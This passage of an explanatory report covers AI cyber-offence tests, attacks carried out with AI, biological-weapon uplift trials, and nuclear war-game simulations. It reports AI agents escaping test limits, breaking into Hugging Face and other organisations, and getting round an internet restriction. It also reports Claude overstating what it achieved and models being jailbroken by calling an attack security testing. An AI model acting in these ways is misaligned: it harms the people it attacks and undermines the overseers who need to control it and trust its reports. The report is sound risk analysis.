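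In other respects the result may understate the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve performance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones.

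GPT-6 Astra was less successful when Irregular, a security company, tested it on current, widely sold software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% on medium ones, up from 15%. Like Zero Energy, these challenges had no planted flaw. Breaking into a particular product can evidently be harder for a model than taking over a network in which many products and settings interact.

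Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that some models searched the internet for solutions in earlier AISI tests, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, so the Astra models could not have succeeded by finding solutions online.

### From a test result to real damage

Several more things have to happen before an ability shown in a test causes harm. An attacker has to obtain a capable model, get around its safeguards, and gain initial access to the target. They then have to avoid the defenders or finish before the defenders can react. There must be something valuable to steal or break, and the victim must be unable to recover quickly. Mathur quotes AISI's researchers on several of these barriers in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

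Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, took a similar view of Zero Energy. He said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

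Obtaining a model is becoming less of a barrier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and its developer cannot withdraw it. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Price was not an obstacle either, since a full run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

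Haigh expects that open-weight models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's will appear during 2027. That forecast assumes the gap stays about the same, which AISI itself considers uncertain.

### Attacks that people carried out with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it described as the first large espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. It said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got the model to carry out the attacks by presenting them as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

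Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output also overstated its results, and some of the passwords it listed as obtained did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims, but it did not name them or quantify the damage. China denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check. The main support for the 80 to 90% figure is therefore Anthropic's own analysis of its records.

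The theft of Mexican government data affected many more people, if the account of it is right. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, said a hacker had used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from several Mexican public bodies, beginning in December 2025. It said the data included documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so it cannot be a count of living people. Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated the activity and banned the accounts involved. But Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. The misuse of Claude is better established than the full extent of the theft, and neither company estimated the financial cost of the harm.

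The evidence became much stronger in the second half of 2026, when several governments described attacks that used a free program called ARTEX. A developer released it in July for authorised security testing. ARTEX takes a goal written in ordinary language and directs AI agents to pursue it, using whichever outside model the user connects. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

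According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and other hackers had used ARTEX since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

Attempts greatly outnumber successes in these campaigns. After a compromise at ConnectWise, a cloud backup supplier, attackers tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. Huntress, a security company, identified at least 162 that they had compromised, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The same article describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine. A success rate of around 5%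 would discourage a gang that had to pay skilled staff for every attempt, but it matters much less when software makes the attempts.

Governments have been attacked too. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October that led it to shut down several applications, most of which it had restored by 19 November. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some of the welfare and pensions department's services offline. Canada found a breach of its online system for export permits on 25 November and restored the system three days later. It did not say who was responsible or whether the attackers had taken any information, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

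Europe's cybersecurity service reportedly found ARTEX in the attack on the Commission. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use ARTEX. These official statements are good evidence that attackers now use AI routinely. They do not show that the attacks would have failed without AI, since state hackers broke into government networks long before they had language models.

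### When developers' own agents attacked

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, and moved to contain them. OpenAI has since said that Astra was not involved.

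OpenAI had given METR access to investigate, and METR published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Early reports had suggested that they were trying to get the test answers.

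The attack on Hugging Face comes close to loss of control. It was not misuse, because no person had told the agents to carry it out. The agents clearly went beyond the limits OpenAI had set. It is less clear whether OpenAI could readily have stopped them, because it did not connect them with the attack until a week after the intrusion. OpenAI was able to act once it had made the connection, and it later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. An agent that could copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown would be much more serious.

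On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of them, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot.

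While comparing two cyber ranges, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and gave them internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

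The evidence for these cases is more reliable than for most criminal attacks because the developers had records of what their agents did, and in OpenAI's case outsiders examined those records. The known harm was limited to the intrusions and the cost of cleaning up, well below the legal threshold for a catastrophe. The cases also show that testing for hacking ability is itself risky, because a realistic test gives a capable agent a reason to attack and some of the means to do it.

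### What cybercrime costs

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. For the first time, it also counted complaints that involved AI. About 22,000 such complaints reported losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of total losses.

That 4% could understate or overstate how much cybercrime AI causes. It includes only cases in which the victim knew or suspected that AI was involved and mentioned it, and someone who loses money to a well-written email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it. But the FBI also counts the whole loss when a criminal used AI for one part of a fraud, even if the fraud would have succeeded anyway.

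The figures also mostly concern fraud rather than the kind of intrusion that AISI tests. Investment scams are the largest category, both overall and among complaints involving AI. Reported losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, are small by comparison because they leave out lost business and the cost of replacing equipment. A hospital's losses from cancelling operations for a week may therefore barely appear in the total.

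There is no official estimate of the share of intrusion losses that AI causes, and the 2025 report covers a period before ARTEX existed. A single theft can also change a year's figures. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing a record $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. That is six times the $1 billion threshold in California's law, so a cyberattack can cause losses on that scale. But the headline mentions no role for AI, and the loss cannot be attributed to AI without evidence that the thieves depended on it.

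### Attackers, defenders and the speed of repair

The abilities that help attackers find flaws can also help defenders find and fix them. In two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to find and fix real problems in a test version of the institute's research platform. One was a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

People who expect AI to help defenders more than attackers point out that defenders have better access to their own systems. They can give a model their source code and network plans, which an attacker would have to steal or work out. When the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw, every customer can benefit. Software makers can also use AI to check new code before selling it, so easy flaws might eventually become rarer.

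The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Willison (2026), a software developer, relays Drew Breunig's view that the owner of a system must now spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. AISI's results lend some support to this view, because models got further on its ranges when it let them use more tokens. Large banks can probably outspend attackers. A small water company may not be able to, although it can share the cost by using software that someone else has checked.

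Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the owner repairs it. Suppose an organisation takes 20 days to install a security update, and criminals need 25 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The organisation is safe with five days to spare. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the organisation is exposed for 19 days, even though it installs the update as fast as before. To be safe again, it has to install the update within a day.

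This is why Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. The Five Eyes agencies had asked for faster repairs in June. AI can help write an update, but someone still has to check that it does not break anything, and a hospital cannot restart its equipment during an operation. There may be no update for very old systems. Haigh advises their owners to take them offline, which is difficult if patients or pensioners depend on them.

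Executive Order 14409 tries to give defenders a head start by letting infrastructure operators work with a new model before its wider release. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind new models, so operators have about that long to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. An organisation benefits little from the head start if it does not install the repairs.

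Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Security staff complained that frontier models often refused legitimate requests, and in August OpenAI gave approved defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By contrast, the FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek that showed no sign of refusing when users described an attack as security testing.

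For now, attackers probably gain more against organisations that are slow to fix their systems. ARTEX is especially effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old staff tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. It creates a lot of suspicious traffic that monitoring could detect, but it often finishes before defenders can respond. Organisations that keep few systems exposed, update them within hours and can isolate an infected machine automatically are much better placed, and can use the same models to look for anything they have missed.

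## How AI could help make biological and chemical weapons, and what trials found

Nobody can safely test a complete biological attack, whereas Britain's AISI can test a complete cyberattack by building a network for a model to break into. Researchers instead test parts of a biological attack, such as how well a model answers biology questions, how much it improves people's answers and plans, and whether it helps beginners do laboratory work with a harmless virus. Models do very well on the questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit in the laboratory for beginners who used mid-2025 models. Developers have released much stronger models since, and Anthropic treats several of its own as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons.

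### From intent to mass harm

Very few people both want to kill at random and have the scientific training to do it with a biological or chemical weapon. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim observes that most people have no desire to commit terrorism. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, who fears that AI will supply the training to someone who wants to kill but lacks it.

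That person would still have to get through four stages, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

| Stage | What has to go right | What a chatbot could add |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The attacker chooses an aim and a method that could work | Finding, combining and explaining scientific literature |
| Materials | The attacker obtains supplies and equipment without alerting anyone | Advice, but it cannot make a supplier sell |
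| Laboratory skill | The attacker makes something that works, and notices when it doesn't | Instructions and troubleshooting, but no hands |
| Release | The weapon reaches many people despite practical obstacles | Planning, but little help with the physical problems |

Every step has to succeed, so the whole plan will probably fail. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of a seven-step plan. If each step has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is less than 1%.

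If AI made one of those steps certain to work, the overall chance would only double, from about 0.8% to 1.6%. If AI raised all seven steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would be about 8%, ten times the original. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is therefore about how many steps AI helps with. The overall chance also can't be higher than the chance of completing the least likely step, so an attacker with a 1% chance of producing a working weapon has at most a 1% chance of success, however good the planning.

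This arithmetic overstates how hard an attack would be for some groups. The steps are related, since a team that is competent at one laboratory task is probably competent at the next, and a patient attacker can repeat a failed step. Even so, money and training don't guarantee success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, yet its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody, though its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

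Forecasts of the very worst outcomes concentrate on biology because a contagious disease, unlike a chemical weapon, can keep spreading from person to person after its release. The harm also depends on the defenders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) defines risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. On that definition, a health service that detects an outbreak early reduces the risk even if AI has made attackers more capable.

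### Answering questions about biology

SecureBio, a nonprofit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why experiments failed and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts who took parts of the test scored 22% on average. The latest models scored 55 to 61% without human help.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether models also help people who know little biology. They gave 57 novices problems to solve on a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it.

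The comparison with experts was not quite even, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while novices had ample time. Only ten novices did the written and multiple-choice tests, and they used the models badly, scoring 28% on the virology test, about half of what recent models score alone. A beginner who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may change a correct answer into a wrong one.

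Experts who test chatbots for AI companies have found some of the answers alarming. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told *The New York Times* that one chatbot volunteered steps he had not thought to ask about (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm.

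A model may give uplift even when the information it provides is already public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting everything in one answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success. Zhang and colleagues' results support his claim, because their control group could search the same internet and did much worse. But their participants never had to carry out what they had written.

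A test question also gives the problem in clear technical language, because an expert wrote it. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe the problem well enough for the model to help, judge whether the answer makes sense, and carry it out by hand.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can express uplift as a ratio. If 10% of people succeed with AI and 5% without it, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI makes it unlikely that one group was simply more talented.

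Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests.

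Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Staff taught them safety but no biology. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

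AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, although they estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered before the trial began.

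### What the null result excludes

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a very large effect on beginners under these conditions. When planning it, the researchers assumed that about 40% of the AI group, or 31 people, would finish the core tasks, but only four did.

The trial's result is poor evidence against a moderate effect. So few participants succeeded that a handful of people could have changed the result. If three more participants with AI had finished, the AI group's success rate would have been 9.1%, about 1.4 times that of the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a benefit if AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if AI had raised it to about 17%.

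Security officials worry about even rarer events. Suppose one in 10,000 people with a harmful plan could succeed today, and AI raised that to two in 10,000. The number of successful attackers would double, but a trial with 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect the change.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues provided the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants did not have to hide their work, release anything or combine the tasks into one project. But the sessions added up to only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and someone with a serious plan might spend a year carrying it out.

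Participants also mostly relied on models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skill would all improve. A repeat with current models and many more participants would be much more informative than further argument about the 2025 figures.

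### Missing information or missing skill?

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons emphasise tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist, for example, knows what healthy cells look like. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

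The trial gives this view some support. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show a technique that a chatbot can only describe. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Other findings count against it. More than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a mentor. The models also made factual errors, often recommending the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that such answers "looked plausible but were wrong".

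SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

The reason beginners failed affects how quickly the risk could change. If the models gave them bad advice, a more accurate model could help them a great deal even without better lab skills, but it would help less if they failed for lack of practice. The evidence suggests that both contributed, so the 2025 result is a weak guide to what beginners could do with the models of late 2026.

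Robots could eventually reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026* reports that language models can already write instructions for machines that handle liquids, but that laboratory robots are not widespread and even advanced laboratories usually need human help.

AI could also help trained scientists, and a trial of beginners cannot measure how much. Some specialised models design proteins or whole genomes. According to Stanford University and the Arc Institute, cited in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, such models produced 16 working designs for viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses may be useful in medicine, but similar tools might also help experts, who already have the laboratory skills that beginners lack, create something new and harmful.

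### What developers conclude about their own models

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This is a lower standard than finding that the models do help, and there was little public evidence either way at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven developers, had published a trial with human participants. The trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

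Anthropic uses two levels for this risk. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. A CB-2 model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The second judgement is becoming harder to make. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. But according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests), this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, the company sells a version for general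 use, Fable, with added safeguards that block certain biology tasks.

These judgements rest on question tests, scored exercises and expert opinion. In one exercise, people used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for a virology task. Average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent, according to *Section 2* of a set of notes on the model's system card. People helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6.

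Anthropic writes the thresholds, chooses the tests and experts, and sells the model. Its assessments deserve some credit when they go against its interests, as when it treats a model as CB-1 and must then run costly filters that sometimes annoy legitimate scientists. Outside checks matter more when Anthropic finds that a model has not reached CB-2, because that finding is more convenient for the company.

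Outside reviewers of the next model agreed in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that it had probably not reached CB-2, but they saw only the public evidence. They pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of this risk, although outsiders had examined the model for other risks. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had given the model too little computing time to show what it could do.

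The evidence is especially limited for chemical weapons. Mythos Preview's chemical review used two experts, and none of these assessments matches the Active Site trial in size or rigour. Although a few specialists can recognise dangerous advice, their reviews cannot show how often a beginner could follow it.

In October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, also from October, reports that the American and British governments' AI testing institutes consider a major biological or chemical attack by people using AI a credible concern.

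### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Since no AI-enabled epidemic has happened, researchers have asked experts to estimate how likely one is. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

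The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The experts' estimate does not establish that the yearly risk has been 1.5% ever since. They were estimating what would follow from a test result they had not yet seen, and they may have assumed that a model able to pass would also be useful in a laboratory. But o3 was one of the models available to the beginners in the Active Site trial, and the AI group did no better on the core tasks, so passing the test was a poor sign of what beginners could do.

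In a second survey, the institute asked how the trial should change the estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

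The 77 forecasters also gave a median chance of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would raise their estimate to 0.7%. But they thought such a result unlikely, since they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

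The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The survey also counted accidental lab leaks as human-caused, so only part of the estimated risk comes from deliberate attacks, and only part of that from AI.

GovAI, a research centre, estimated the risk from lone attackers with a model that combines historical cases and expert opinion. It assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and would also help them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and from 0.1% to 0.6% in the summary on GovAI's website. Both are roughly sixfold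 increases, but the assumed improvement is much larger than anything the Active Site trial detected.

| Forecast | Yearly chance before the assumed change | Yearly chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on the test |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 0.3% | 1.25% if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus |
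| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% if a new trial finds fivefold uplift |
| GovAI, lone attackers only | 0.15% | 1.0% if AI improves both skill and planning |

In late 2025, *Forecasted Questions*, from the online forecasting site RAND Forecasting Initiative, showed a 7% consensus probability that bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. That is a little under 2% a year. The question is broader because it includes diseases of animals and crops, so the estimate does not contradict the lower figures.

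The yearly estimates in the table all exclude smaller attacks. An attack that killed 60 people could qualify as a catastrophe under California's law but would be far too small to count in these forecasts.

### How much safeguards could help

The experts in the first survey thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. They estimated the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. With two kinds of safeguard in place, their estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. One was keeping frontier models closed and protecting them against jailbreaking, the use of special prompts to get around a model's restrictions. The other was laws in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

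Current safeguards do not meet the first condition. Open-weight models are already publicly available, and closed models also give out sensitive information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Some scientists fear that stricter filters would slow medical research.

Checks on DNA orders work whichever AI model an attacker uses, because they apply when the attacker tries to obtain materials. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in autumn 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The survey's estimate assumed that other major economies would have similar laws, so that an attacker could not simply order from abroad.

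Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that the lab will use AI to develop medicines and vaccines, and will also work to prevent misuse. Faster vaccines would reduce deaths even if an attacker got through every earlier stage.

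## Nuclear weapons and military use of AI

AI could help someone build their first nuclear weapon. This is also the main fear about AI and biological weapons. But because nine states already have nuclear weapons, AI could also mislead the officers who watch for an attack, or speed up a crisis until leaders have no time to stop it. Laws and company policies on frontier AI mostly address bomb-building, as part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Armed forces also use frontier models in conventional war, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over the company's limits on that use.

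### Help with building a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). A chatbot can explain how a reactor works but cannot supply this material. Making it takes large industrial plants, years of work and specialised equipment that governments try to track. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that a state might be able to make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

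Design knowledge has for decades been a weaker barrier to building a nuclear weapon than access to fissile material. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. They had no fissile material and built nothing. A group without the material would therefore gain little from a chatbot that was good at weapon design.

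To cause a nuclear explosion, a non-state group would have to make, buy or steal fissile material without anyone noticing, build a working device and get it to a target. AI might be more help to a state that already has enrichment plants, by saving its engineers time. But that state also has trained engineers, and there is little public evidence of how much a model would add. This may be why OpenAI studies nuclear weapons without setting full thresholds for them.

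Companies find this risk hard to test because much of the dangerous information is secret. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear warheads. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs for distinguishing questions about weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. In 2025 Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

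To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

The second result, that the classifier raised no false alarms, is weak evidence because the test included few harmless prompts. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all the labels were correct, which implies that only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations could easily make no mistakes on 80 prompts, but it would raise 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second step to clear them. It also caught company testers who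 did not know it was running. Nobody can say how many dangerous conversations it misses, and it does not cover open-weight models that people run in private.

### AI in warning and command systems

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm.

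AI could make such errors less likely by comparing data from more sensors. It could also make them more persuasive, because an officer may find a fluent written assessment harder to doubt than a warning light. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train warning systems on simulations and test launches. AI could cause a war in this way only if it reported an attack that was not happening, and people believed the report and acted before other evidence showed it was false.

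States disclose little about the software in their nuclear systems, so there is no good public evidence that any of them relies on a frontier model for warning or launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These promises cover the final decision, but a model could still shape the information and options a leader sees before making it.

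### Language models in simulated crises

A crisis could also escalate without a false alarm. If both sides use AI to plan and respond faster, each may feel forced to act before it understands what the other is doing. Researchers cannot observe this in a real nuclear crisis, so they study it in simulations where language models play the leaders or advise them.

Jensen and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most escalated, and in rare cases their arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

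In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with newer models. In each of 21 games, two models led rival nuclear superpowers and moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

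| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, always through a simulated accident |

In Payne's games, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

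Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and asked for one recommendation each time. They varied the country the model was advising and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

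Part of the gap between under 2% and 64% to 86% comes from how the two studies counted nuclear use. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 27% of games of that length. The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's models were rivals in a contest that always produced a winner, while the CSIS models gave advice once and never saw the consequences. Neither study shows what a real leader would do after reading a model's advice. Payne says researchers need to check such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning.

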